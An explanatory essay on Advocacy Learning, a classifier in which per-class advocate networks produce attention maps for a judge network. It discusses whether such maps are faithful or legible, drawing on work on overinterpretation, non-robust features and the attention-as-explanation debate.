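# Explaining a deep judge: class-conditional attention, argument maps and whether people can read them

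## Classifiers in which each class argues before a judge

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as shirt, sandal or bag. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of parameters tuned on labelled examples. They usually output a probability for each class, but the output doesn't show which parts of the picture mattered. This is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the classification or dispute it.

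One response is to build the selection of relevant parts into the network itself. An attention map assigns each part of an input (or of some representation inside the network) a weight that determines how strongly the network passes that part on. A weight of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it. Anyone can view such a map as a picture, which is probably why people so readily take attention maps for explanations.

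An ordinary attention network computes one attention map per image. *Advocacy Learning* (Fox and Wiens, 2019) instead computes one for each class. Each class has a network, called an advocate, that selects parts of the image to support that class. Another network, called the judge, receives all the selections and outputs the class probabilities. The system is unusual mainly in the objective used to train the advocates.

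### From picture to verdict

Fashion-MNIST, one of the image sets in their experiments, is a convenient example. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced the dataset, which was built from product photographs on the website of the clothing retailer Zalando. It contains 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes include trousers, pullovers, coats, shirts and ankle boots. It uses the same format as MNIST, an older and easier collection of handwritten digits.

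The picture x is a grid of 784 brightness values. An encoder, a convolutional network that all the advocates share, turns x into a more compact description. Ten decoders, one for each class, take this description as input. Decoder i outputs the argument map for class i, a grid a_i of the same size as the picture, with every entry between 0 and 1. These maps are unrelated to the diagrams of premises and conclusions that philosophers call argument maps. They are called class-conditional because each image yields one map per class.

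The system next multiplies map and picture, pixel by pixel:

e_i = a_i ⊙ x

The product e_i is the evidence for class i. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and the trouser map gives it weight 0.5, the trouser evidence at that pixel is 0.4. The judge is another convolutional network. Its input is all ten pieces of evidence together, E = [e_1, …, e_10], which contain 7,840 numbers, and its output is a probability ŷ[i] for each class. The verdict is the class with the highest probability.

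The weights can dim a picture but can never brighten it or add anything to it, so an advocate can only leave things out. A pixel with weight 0.1 still reaches the judge, which can learn to amplify faint inputs, and a pixel that one advocate has removed entirely may arrive intact in another's evidence. Where the picture is black, zero times any weight is zero, so any pattern the map has there never reaches the judge, which receives the evidence and not the map.

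The order of the ten slots is also fixed, so the judge always receives the trouser evidence in the same slot. But the architecture doesn't require the judge to treat that evidence as a reason for trousers. A pattern in that slot could instead raise the probability of shirt.

### Three objectives

Fox and Wiens point out that this architecture alone would be no different from a network with several attention channels. The system differs because its judge and advocates are trained on different objectives.

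The judge's objective is the standard one for classification. If y is the true class, training adjusts the judge to minimise

L_judge = −log ŷ[y]

This quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is zero when the judge assigns probability 1 to the true class and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

A competing advocate for class i minimises

L_i = −log ŷ[i]

on every training example, whatever the picture shows. Suppose the picture is a shirt, and the judge currently gives shirt 0.7 and trousers 0.1. The judge's loss is about 0.36, and so is the shirt advocate's, since for that advocate the two formulas coincide. The trouser advocate's loss is about 2.3, and training will change its map in whatever way raises the probability of trousers for this shirt. The probabilities must sum to one, so any gain for trousers comes out of the other nine classes. This is the sense in which the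 advocates compete, and in which Fox and Wiens speak of deception: nine of the ten advocates are, on any given image, being tuned towards a wrong answer.

An honest advocate uses the same formula when i = y and has a loss of zero otherwise, so the trouser advocate trains only on trousers. "Honest" describes only this training signal. An honest advocate still produces a map for every image, and the trouser advocate's map for a shirt is an extrapolation from trousers because it was never trained directly on shirts.

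For each training batch, the procedure updates the judge and then each advocate using its own loss, holding the rest of the system fixed during each update. It corrects an advocate only through the judge, by calculating how a small change in a_i would alter e_i and how that would alter ŷ[i], then adjusting the advocate's parameters accordingly. The advocate therefore learns what changes this particular judge's output at this stage of its training. The only term in the objective that applies directly to the maps is a penalty proportional to the sum of their weights, which favours sparse maps. No term rewards a map for resembling the class or for making sense to a person.

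Fox and Wiens compared the two versions with two baselines. Their Attention Net has a single attention map. Their Multi-Attention Net has the same architecture as the advocacy system, with one map for each class in number, but it is trained end to end to minimise −log ŷ[y]. No map is tied to a particular class, so training divides the work among the maps in whatever way lowers the shared loss. The Multi-Attention Net is the more important baseline because any difference between it and the advocacy system must come from the training objectives.

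### How well it classifies

The table gives Fox and Wiens's main results as averages over five training runs, with standard deviations. The last column comes from hospital records and uses a different measure, explained below.

| Network | What trains the maps | MNIST accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST accuracy (%) | Hospital deaths, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Net | Judge's loss, one map | 99.16 ± 0.30 | 89.71 ± 0.86 | 83.29 ± 0.84 |
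| Multi-Attention Net | Judge's loss, one map per class | 99.33 ± 0.09 | 90.11 ± 0.40 | 82.80 ± 0.94 |
| Honest Advocacy Net | Own class's loss, own examples only | 99.32 ± 0.08 | 90.81 ± 0.34 | 83.22 ± 0.93 |
| Advocacy Net | Own class's loss, all examples | 99.42 ± 0.05 | 91.62 ± 0.41 | 77.73 ± 1.43 |

On MNIST the differences are tiny, with only nine images in a test set of ten thousand separating the Advocacy Net from the Multi-Attention Net. Fashion-MNIST has more room for improvement. There, having several maps adds 0.40 points, assigning them to classes adds another 0.70, and letting the advocates compete adds a further 0.81. The last gain is surprising, because competition trains most of the system to mislead the rest.

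The shared encoder seems to be part of the answer. When Fox and Wiens gave each advocate its own encoder, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST dropped to 86.47% for the competing version and 89.29% for the honest version, so competition now lowered accuracy. They suggest that sharing an encoder lets the advocates balance one another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the competing version also beat the Multi-Attention Net (83.47% against 79.73%), but both scores were poor by the standards of the time, and the advantage vanished when a much larger judge replaced the original.

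The Advocacy Net did worse than the Attention Net on hospital records. The task, from *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019), is to use 17 variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and glucose, from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 50%. The Advocacy Net scored 77.73% and the Attention Net 83.29%. Fox and Wiens write that the Advocacy Net did "slightly worse", but this understates the difference, since its shortfall from a perfect score was a third larger. The honest version of the Advocacy Net scored about the same as the baselines.

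They suspected three causes. Dimming can make a shirt look like trousers, or an 8 like a 9, but scaling down a sick patient's vital signs may not make them resemble a healthy patient's. The task also has only two classes, and they are very unequal in size, since about 13% of the test patients died. Two altered versions of MNIST test the last two possibilities separately. With unequal numbers of training examples per digit, the Advocacy Net still beat the Attention Net, 99.17% to 98.68%. With only 4s and 9s to tell apart, it lost, 98.72% to 99.23%. Having only two advocates therefore seems a more likely cause than imbalance, but neither experiment tests the explanation about vital signs.

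These accuracies are unimpressive, and they are not the reason to study advocacy learning, a small result from 2019. Networks had already passed 99.7% on MNIST before 2017, as Xiao and colleagues note. Their own benchmark includes a support-vector machine, a much simpler kind of classifier, that reaches 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST, almost the same as the Attention Net. Hsing and Tu (2026), in *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat MNIST as little more than a sanity check. On Fashion-MNIST, they found that an ordinary network with a single convolution layer reached 92.5% and their own two-layer design reached 93.7%, though they report the best test score seen during training, which slightly inflates both numbers.

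The reason is that an Advocacy Net keeps the case for each class separate and has a distinct component that decides between them, which few classifiers do. Fox and Wiens compare it with AI debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in which two agents take turns revealing pixels to a classifier trained beforehand. Unlike those agents, which choose the class they defend, each advocate in an Advocacy Net is permanently assigned one, and the judge is trained alongside the advocates. Later work has also used the adversarial format for explanation. For example, *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) explains an already trained classifier through a debate between two agents.

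### Faithful, plausible, legible

Whether a picture of ten argument maps is an explanation depends on which of three properties one means, and people routinely confuse them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it looks reasonable to people and *faithful* if it reflects what drove the model's output. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a text generator that has learned from human-written explanations and adds a justification to each prediction of another model. The justifications read well, but nothing connects them to the computation that produced the predictions. They also describe how this could do damage if a court received a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistook the explanation for the model's real grounds.

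On faithfulness, advocacy learning resembles a two-stage text classifier, in which the first stage selects some words from a document and the second predicts from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the second stage's input as h ⊙ x, a mask times the text. An advocate's evidence has the same form, though in the text classifier h contains only zeros and ones. Researchers commonly accept the selected words as a faithful explanation, since words left out cannot have influenced the second stage. An Advocacy Net offers a weaker version of that guarantee. The ten pieces of evidence are everything the judge received, but they do not show how the judge used them. Even for the stricter text system, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that knowing exactly what the first stage selected does not make the selection a useful explanation.

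Their earlier paper adds two cautions that apply here. First, a model said to be interpretable by design has to pass the same tests as any other. Researchers assumed for years that attention was inherently interpretable, until experiments cast doubt on it. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the full computation loses something. The sensible question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for this task and this kind of input.

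Researchers define *legible* inconsistently, as Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Most of the definitions concern the written reasoning of language models. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call reasoning legible if a human can read and follow it, even when it gives no information about the final answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use a stricter definition, under which reasoning must be clear and easy enough to check that a reader would notice errors. Their model is a court's written opinion, which lets outsiders examine whether the decision is sound.

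The demanding sense of "legible" is the useful one for a judge's evidence: people can use the evidence to predict the verdict or to check it. One test is to show someone the ten pieces of evidence for a shirt with the judge's output covered. The evidence is legible if that person can say which class the judge will choose and can tell when a choice rests on something silly. Evidence can faithfully record what the judge received and still fail this test, if the person sees only grey smudges and has to guess.

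Fox and Wiens close by warning that a judge with enough capacity will by default find uninterpretable evidence convincing. They propose either training the network to be interpretable or applying existing methods for interpreting networks after training, but leave both to future work. They measure the accuracy of every variant, but not whether anyone could predict a verdict from the evidence. For a given shirt, they also don't show which of the ten pieces of evidence affected the verdict, or whether the pixels in the trouser slot counted for or against trousers.

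## Why a deep judge accepts evidence people cannot read

Near the end of their paper, Fox and Wiens warn that if the judge is a high-capacity nonlinear network, "the evidence it may find convincing will, by default, be uninterpretable." High capacity means, roughly, having enough layers and parameters to represent very complicated functions of the input. Evidence for a class is convincing if it raises the judge's probability for that class. Fox and Wiens give no argument for their claim, and none of their experiments tests it directly, but an argument is easy to reconstruct from two premises: training never rewards an advocate for being readable, and a deep judge responds to patterns people don't notice.

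### What the advocates' objective rewards

The advocates' objective scores a map only by its effect on the judge's output. Suppose dimming a sleeve would raise the probability of trousers by 0.02, while scattering faint dots over the collar would raise it by 0.03. Training would favour the dots, even if they mean little to a person.

The sparsity penalty may not make maps easier to read, even though it leaves fewer parts highlighted. Fox and Wiens describe the honest network's maps as "denser (and thus more interpretable)" than the competing network's. This is an impression from looking at examples, not a measurement, but it makes sense because a shirt reduced to forty scattered pixels no longer looks like a shirt.

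Still, a system can produce readable evidence without being rewarded for it, if readable evidence happens to work best. In one of their examples, the honest trouser advocate receives a picture of a shirt and emphasises its two sides, which anyone can see resemble trouser legs. If judges responded only to shapes like these, advocates would have to use readable evidence even without a reward for it. So the argument depends mostly on what the judge responds to.

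### Sums and combinations

A linear judge is the natural comparison. It gives each class c a score,

s_c = b_c + Σ_i Σ_p w_{c,i,p} · e_{i,p}

where e_{i,p} is pixel p of the evidence in slot i, w_{c,i,p} is a learned weight, and b_c is a constant. The class with the highest score wins. Each pixel in each slot adds its own amount, weight times brightness, regardless of what the other pixels do. Anyone can therefore list the contributions to a verdict and total them by advocate, finding perhaps that the trouser evidence added 3.1 to the trouser score and took 0.4 off the shirt score. Those totals are exact.

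For a nonlinear judge there may be no such list. Take a judge that receives only two cells, u and v, each either lit (1) or dark (0), and that accepts a class only if exactly one cell is lit:

output = u + v − 2uv

Lighting the left cell raises the output from 0 to 1 if the right cell is dark, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the right cell is lit. Its average effect over the two cases is zero. The same is true of the right cell, so neither has a contribution of its own.

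No linear judge can match this one's decisions. It would have to give "left only" and "right only" positive scores, and "both" and "neither" scores of zero or less. But in a linear judge, the scores for "left only" and "right only" add up to w_u + w_v + 2b, and so do the scores for "both" and "neither". The same sum would have to be both positive and zero or less, which is impossible.

Suppose an advocate receives a picture with both cells lit. It can win by darkening either one. If it darkens the right cell, its map highlights the left, and a person looking at the map will conclude that the left cell is evidence for the class. But the left cell was just as bright in the original picture, which the judge would have rejected, so darkening the right cell is what changed the verdict.

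Anyone who knows this judge's simple rule, "exactly one", can still predict every verdict. So nonlinearity doesn't make a judge illegible by itself, but it does mean that the reader needs to know the rule as well as the individual pixels. A judge with 7,840 inputs has about 30.7 million pairs of inputs that might interact in this way, before counting larger groups, and nothing requires a deep network to use combinations that have a short description.

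A linear judge isn't necessarily legible either. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes several senses in which a model can be transparent. One is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. By that standard, Lipton argues, neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear judge over ten maps of 784 pixels and ten classes has 78,400 weights. At one multiplication a second, a person would need almost 22 hours to check its verdict on a single image of a shirt.

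A linear judge does better on decomposability, Lipton's term for having an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts the linear models in its benchmark as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight indicate a feature's contribution. Lipton is more cautious about weights, noting that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Argument maps would make this problem severe, because the ten values a judge receives for one location are ten dimmed copies of the same pixel. If two advocates always pass a pixel on at equal strength, weights of +5 and −4 give the same scores as weights of +1 and 0, so a reader can learn nothing from the sign of the second weight.

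The warning is limited to nonlinear judges, but a linear judge can also respond to changes that are too faint to see. Suppose 400 lit pixels in one slot each have a weight of −0.5 for trousers. Dimming each pixel by 0.01 raises the trouser score by 2. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, this multiplies the odds of trousers by about seven against any class whose score doesn't change. So a linear judge's score can be accounted for exactly, but its evidence can be as unreadable as a deep judge's.

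### How little of a picture is enough

Two studies from around the time of the Advocacy Net shaped the discussion of whether trained classifiers respond to patterns that people don't notice. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of a picture a network needs. The method starts from the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence in its own prediction the least. For CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, to keep confidence at that level.

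They then kept only the top-ranked 5% of pixels in each test picture, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero. The table gives the accuracy of three standard networks trained on full pictures, and of people.

| What is visible | ResNet20 (%) | ResNet18 (%) | VGG16 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 | about 94 |
| Top-ranked 5% of pixels | 92.48 | 94.76 | 93.27 | 19.2 |
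| Random 5% of pixels | 9.98 | 10.08 | 10.02 | not tested |

The networks lost almost no accuracy, while human accuracy fell most of the way to the 10% expected from guessing. The human figure of 19.2% comes from only four participants, who each labelled 100 pictures at three levels of masking, but a larger sample is very unlikely to close a gap of more than 70 points. Human accuracy rose steadily with the share of visible pixels, which is another reason to doubt that a sparsity penalty helps readers.

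Carter and colleagues used the term overinterpretation for this failure, in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. It also appeared on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where a network called Inception v3 needed on average 9% of a picture's pixels to stay 90% confident. For a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

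These experiments are closely relevant to advocacy learning because an advocate does much the same search, looking for a small selection of existing pixels that keeps the probability of one class high. The experiments show that such selections exist and that people can't read them. But the networks in the experiments had trained on whole pictures, whereas the judge in an Advocacy Net trains only on what the advocates pass on and can adapt to it.

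Carter and colleagues also argue that the small subsets contain real statistical signal, since a new ResNet18 trained only on them reached 94.96% accuracy on the matching test subsets. I trust that number more than the conclusion, because the original network's predictions determined which pixels survived, so the arrangement of those pixels may have revealed the class. Poor transfer between networks fits this suspicion. One ResNet18 classified the subsets from another, identical except for its random starting point, with only 25.8% accuracy.

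*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) also narrowed the finding, by applying a version of the same search to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It used four random ImageNet pictures and five random labels, including "shovel" and "gibbon". For every combination, the search found a sparse set of pixels that the network assigned to the random label with over 90% confidence. A sufficient subset therefore need not be what the network used for its original decision, and the search behaves more like an attack than a diagnosis. This weakens the case that ordinary classifiers rely on such pixels. But it is a problem for advocacy learning, because a competing shovel advocate is trained to get a confident "shovel" out of a picture of something else.

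Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used a different search to compare 15 ImageNet networks in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, kept its original classification with 5.4% of the pixels on average, while three older Inception networks needed between 23% and 25%. But more capacity does not always mean less readable evidence. Within one family of vision transformers, the "large" model needed 9.9% of the pixels and two "huge" ones needed 10.3% and 15.6%. The sizes also depend on the method. Inception v3 needed 24% here just to keep the same top class, against 9% in the earlier study for 90% confidence. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets behind wrong answers than right ones, while Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones. Both studies found that a small part of a picture is often enough, and that different networks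 rely on different parts.

### Predictive patterns that look like noise

The other study concerns adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, although a classifier changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these alterations work because they change patterns that really do predict the class. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the class:

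E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst small alteration δ that the definition allows:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this further condition is non-robust. It helps on ordinary pictures, but a change too small to notice can reverse what it indicates.

To show that pictures contain useful features people cannot see, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture imperceptibly until a standard network output that class, and gave the picture the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "ship". New networks trained on this set scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet,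 they scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training. In a harsher version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong class. The networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. They must have learned to recognise real ships almost entirely from alterations that nobody could see.

An argument map can make alterations this small. A weight of 0.98 lowers a pixel of brightness 0.8 by 0.016, or about 4/255, a common limit in such experiments. In a displayed map, 0.98 looks the same as 1. Weights can only dim pixels, but dimming the whole picture slightly leaves room to raise or lower individual pixels relative to the rest. This is possible but has not been observed in Advocacy Nets, where the sparsity penalty discourages maps full of weights near 1.

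The result held up well when Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Networks that learned only from non-robust features reached 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where it gives 50%. Networks trained to resist small alterations lost 2 to 12 points on ordinary test images, though most did much better on images that had been blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded. Non-robust features therefore add several points of accuracy on familiar data, so training a judge for accuracy encourages it to use them.

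There is more doubt about how general these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them on networks that first learn from unlabelled pictures, for instance by recognising two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. On CIFAR-10, such training on non-robust features alone gave 43% of the accuracy available from full pictures, while robust features gave 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This hardly helps an Advocacy Net, because its judge learns from labels, and the shortcuts work in that setting.

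Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) replicated the 2019 result but found that it doesn't cover all adversarial examples. Some exploit flaws in a single trained network and contain no predictive pattern. They built examples that didn't fool other copies of the network. Applying random crops, flips and small colour changes of the kind used in training to these examples restored the correct answer about 86% of the time.

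The distinction matters for a judge that trains alongside its advocates. Responding to a blind spot raises the judge's loss, because a blind spot predicts nothing, so further training should close the ones that advocates find. Responding to a predictive pattern lowers the loss, so training should preserve that response as long as the advocates can't fake the pattern too often. In this respect competition resembles training against adversarial examples. The evidence on whether such training pushes a network towards features people can see is discouraging. Carter and colleagues still found meaningless sufficient subsets in a network trained to resist adversarial alterations, and Fox and Wiens thought the maps from the competing network were harder to interpret.

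People can partly read some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, and their guesses were well above chance for most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with recognisable ones and may be more interpretable than they appear. Other patterns are much harder to see. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) shows pictures altered to fit a different category for a vision transformer, with almost no visible change. The premise about the judge is therefore true of many patterns, but "uninterpretable" is too strong a word for all of them.

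### Larger judges and frozen judges

Fox and Wiens varied the judge's capacity and saw large changes in the results. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the original judge with ResNet-110, a much deeper network, and also changed the training schedule.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Original judge (%) | ResNet-110 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Attention Net | 79.73 | 92.01 |
| Honest Advocacy Net | not reported | 92.68 |
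| Advocacy Net | 83.47 | 30.54 |

The competing version collapsed, while the honest version slightly outperformed the Multi-Attention Net. High capacity alone can't explain the collapse, because a stronger judge helped in another experiment. In that experiment, the judge had one to five blocks of layers and the advocates had one to three. The competing network did best with a high-capacity judge and low-capacity advocates, reaching 99.46%, while no setting of the Multi-Attention Net exceeded 99.34%. The paper suggests that a very large judge can use evidence better but may also learn slowly, which leaves it open to deception in the meantime.

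The competing network depends heavily on a judge that keeps learning. When the researchers froze the judge in fully trained networks and kept training the advocates, the competing network's performance fell by 85%, while the honest network's didn't change. With ten classes and a starting accuracy above 90%, that drop leaves the competing network close to guessing.

The difference arises because an honest advocate has the same objective as the judge on every picture it trains on, while most competing advocates have an opposing one. A frozen judge can't learn to discount whatever these competing advocates discover. The accuracy of a competing network therefore depends on the judge continually correcting for what the advocates have learned, not just on its ability to recognise good evidence.

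These experiments test whether advocates can move a judge to the wrong class. They don't support the warning, which is about legibility, because either problem can occur without the other. An advocate might mislead a judge with evidence that anyone can read, for example by blacking out the middle of a shirt until it looks like trousers to people as well. A judge that no advocate misleads may still rely on specks that people cannot read. The honest network with the ResNet-110 judge classified 92.68% of the pictures correctly, but that accuracy doesn't measure how legible its evidence was. The network's stability under a frozen judge also doesn't show that the judge is hard to fool, because honest advocates never train to fool it. Testing the warning would require varying the judge's capacity and measuring how well people predict its verdicts from the evidence.

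### What "by default" concedes

The words "by default" limit the warning to systems where nobody has done anything to make the evidence readable. With that limit, the warning is well supported as a statement of risk. Unreadable patterns that affect classifiers' outputs are common and often improve accuracy, and nothing in the advocates' objective discourages using them. The words also imply that the outcome isn't inevitable. A different objective, a judge restricted in what it can respond to, or an explanation of the trained judge might change it.

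A post-hoc explanation can reveal that a judge depends on evidence people can't read, but removing that dependence means changing the judge or the way it trains. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that designers will have to build human priors into training. Carter and colleagues make a similar point about overinterpretation. If a classifier relies on nonsensical pixels, a faithful method should return those pixels, and a method that returns a tidy outline of the object instead will mislead its users.

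## Reading the maps directly

The quickest way to check a verdict is to look at the ten argument maps beside the original picture. The only conclusion that follows from them with certainty is that the judge never received the brightness of a pixel whose weight is zero in all ten maps. Confirming that all ten weights are zero requires checking the value of the largest one, because a weight of 0.02 looks black on a screen.

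Even this conclusion is limited, because each advocate computes its map from the whole picture. The weights on a shirt's sleeve can therefore depend on a collar that the map erases. The pattern of what remains may still convey something about the collar after its brightness is removed, which is the problem of encoding.

### Gating and mixing

An argument map acts as a gate on the raw input. Most research on whether attention explains anything concerns a different operation. In a typical text model, an encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, h_t, called its representation. An attention layer then gives each word a weight α_t, with all the weights summing to one, and adds up the representations:

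h = Σ_t α_t · h_t

The classifier receives only this sum, but in most encoders each word's representation also includes information from the surrounding words. In "the film was not good", the numbers stored for "film" may already reflect the negative opinion, in which case a weight of zero on "not" removes very little of its effect. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers, repeat this mixing in each layer. Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and process them as a language model processes words. The patches and words are both called tokens.

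In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns, and trained models under a penalty that discouraged attention to those pronouns. They then set the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. A model that applied attention to each word separately fell to about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. A BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and carries information from word to word, still got over 99% right, so a zero weight on a pronoun did not mean that the BiLSTM had ignored it.

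An Advocacy Net resembles the simpler of these models because its maps multiply pixels before anything has mixed them, so a weight of zero is guaranteed to remove the pixel it multiplies. That guarantee would not hold if the maps acted inside the judge, on features that each summarise a region of the picture.

### Misreading an argument map

In one figure, Fox and Wiens show all the evidence for a single picture, the shirt whose sides the trouser advocate emphasised. Each column shows a typical item of one class and, below it, what the honest advocate for that class passed on. The trouser column is their most persuasive example, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

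Every advocate produces a map for every picture, so neither the existence of a map nor its resemblance to a class is evidence for that class. A map's total brightness doesn't measure the strength of the case either, because the sparsity penalty favors leaving the other pixels dark when a few are enough to raise the class's probability. The bottom row of the figure shows evidence from the Multi-Attention Net, and its columns are in no meaningful order.

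The figure also doesn't show what the judge did with the sides of the shirt. A bright area is one the advocate passed to the judge. The judge may have ignored it, counted it towards trousers, or treated two bright strips in the trouser slot as a sign of a shirt. The denser maps of honest advocates are easier to look at, but they are no better a guide to what the judge used.

Missing strokes are harder to show in an argument map. Many people would explain why a handwritten digit is a 4 and not a 9 by pointing to the gap at the top. In MNIST that gap is black, so the evidence is the same whether an advocate for 4 puts its full weight there or none. The judge can still respond to the gap, since a network's output may well depend on a stroke being absent, but no argument map can highlight it in the evidence. A person looking for the reason will find only the strokes that a 4 and a 9 share.

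The judge also can't always distinguish a gap in the original image from one that an advocate created. Averaged over five runs, the competing Advocacy Net mistook 8s for 9s more often than the Multi-Attention Net did, but it didn't mistake 9s for 8s more often. Fox and Wiens's explanation is that dimming part of an 8 can make it look like a 9, whereas turning a 9 into an 8 requires adding a stroke. Someone who sees only the evidence for 9 may see a convincing 9, so the original image has to be shown beside it.

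This assumes that black is stored as zero. Many training programs first subtract the average brightness, which makes black a negative number. A weight of zero then produces average grey instead of black, and a weight on the background changes what the judge receives. Anyone reading the maps of a real system should first check how it stores black.

Some of the structure in a map is unrelated to the picture. Fox and Wiens found a checkerboard texture in the maps of both the Advocacy Nets and the Multi-Attention Nets. This is a known side effect of the layers that decoders use to enlarge a coarse grid. The filters in these layers can overlap unevenly and so favour some pixels at regular intervals. Averaging an advocate's maps over many different pictures should make the texture easier to see. Blurring it away for display could hide information that affected the decision, because the judge received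 the checkered version and may have learned to use it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had the same argument about text classifiers, with far more experiments. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention explains a prediction, it should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and very different attention weights should produce a different prediction.

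The ranking test compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly. It used Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across tasks and classes, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for a BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for an encoder that kept the words separate. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the BiLSTM mixing information between words. Deleting words one at a time and comparing the effects with attention gave similarly weak correlations for the BiLSTM, from 0.05 to 0.44.

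To test the other requirement, they held a trained model fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste". Concentrating them on "was" instead gave the same output, and shuffling them at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01, and for many texts the difference came close to the maximum possible. The hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. These notes tend to contain a few telltale words, and moving attention off those words did change the prediction.

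Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention identifies the important representations among those entering the attention layer, regardless of how earlier layers had mixed information into them. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the classification changed. In networks that attend to whole sentences, only about 8% to 12% of documents changed classification when the top-weighted sentence was removed but not when a random one was. For 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the classification. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

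They then removed items in order of weight until the decision changed. Ranking by gradients often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model with an encoder, the cases where gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered the cases where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Models without an encoder required far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients, or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) later found the same pattern in a different way, with attention correlating better with the importance of intermediate representations than with that of the input words.

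Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) gave the main reply in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the evidence on rankings convincing, but objected to the replaced weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned alongside the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no actual model produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation among possibly several, so the existence of another doesn't refute it.

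They proposed four tests. One gives every word equal weight and retrains the model. On two news-sorting tasks, this lowered F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights makes little difference when a model hardly needs attention, so these tasks can't settle the question. Another test retrains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies anyway. It varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the extreme alternatives found for them less impressive.

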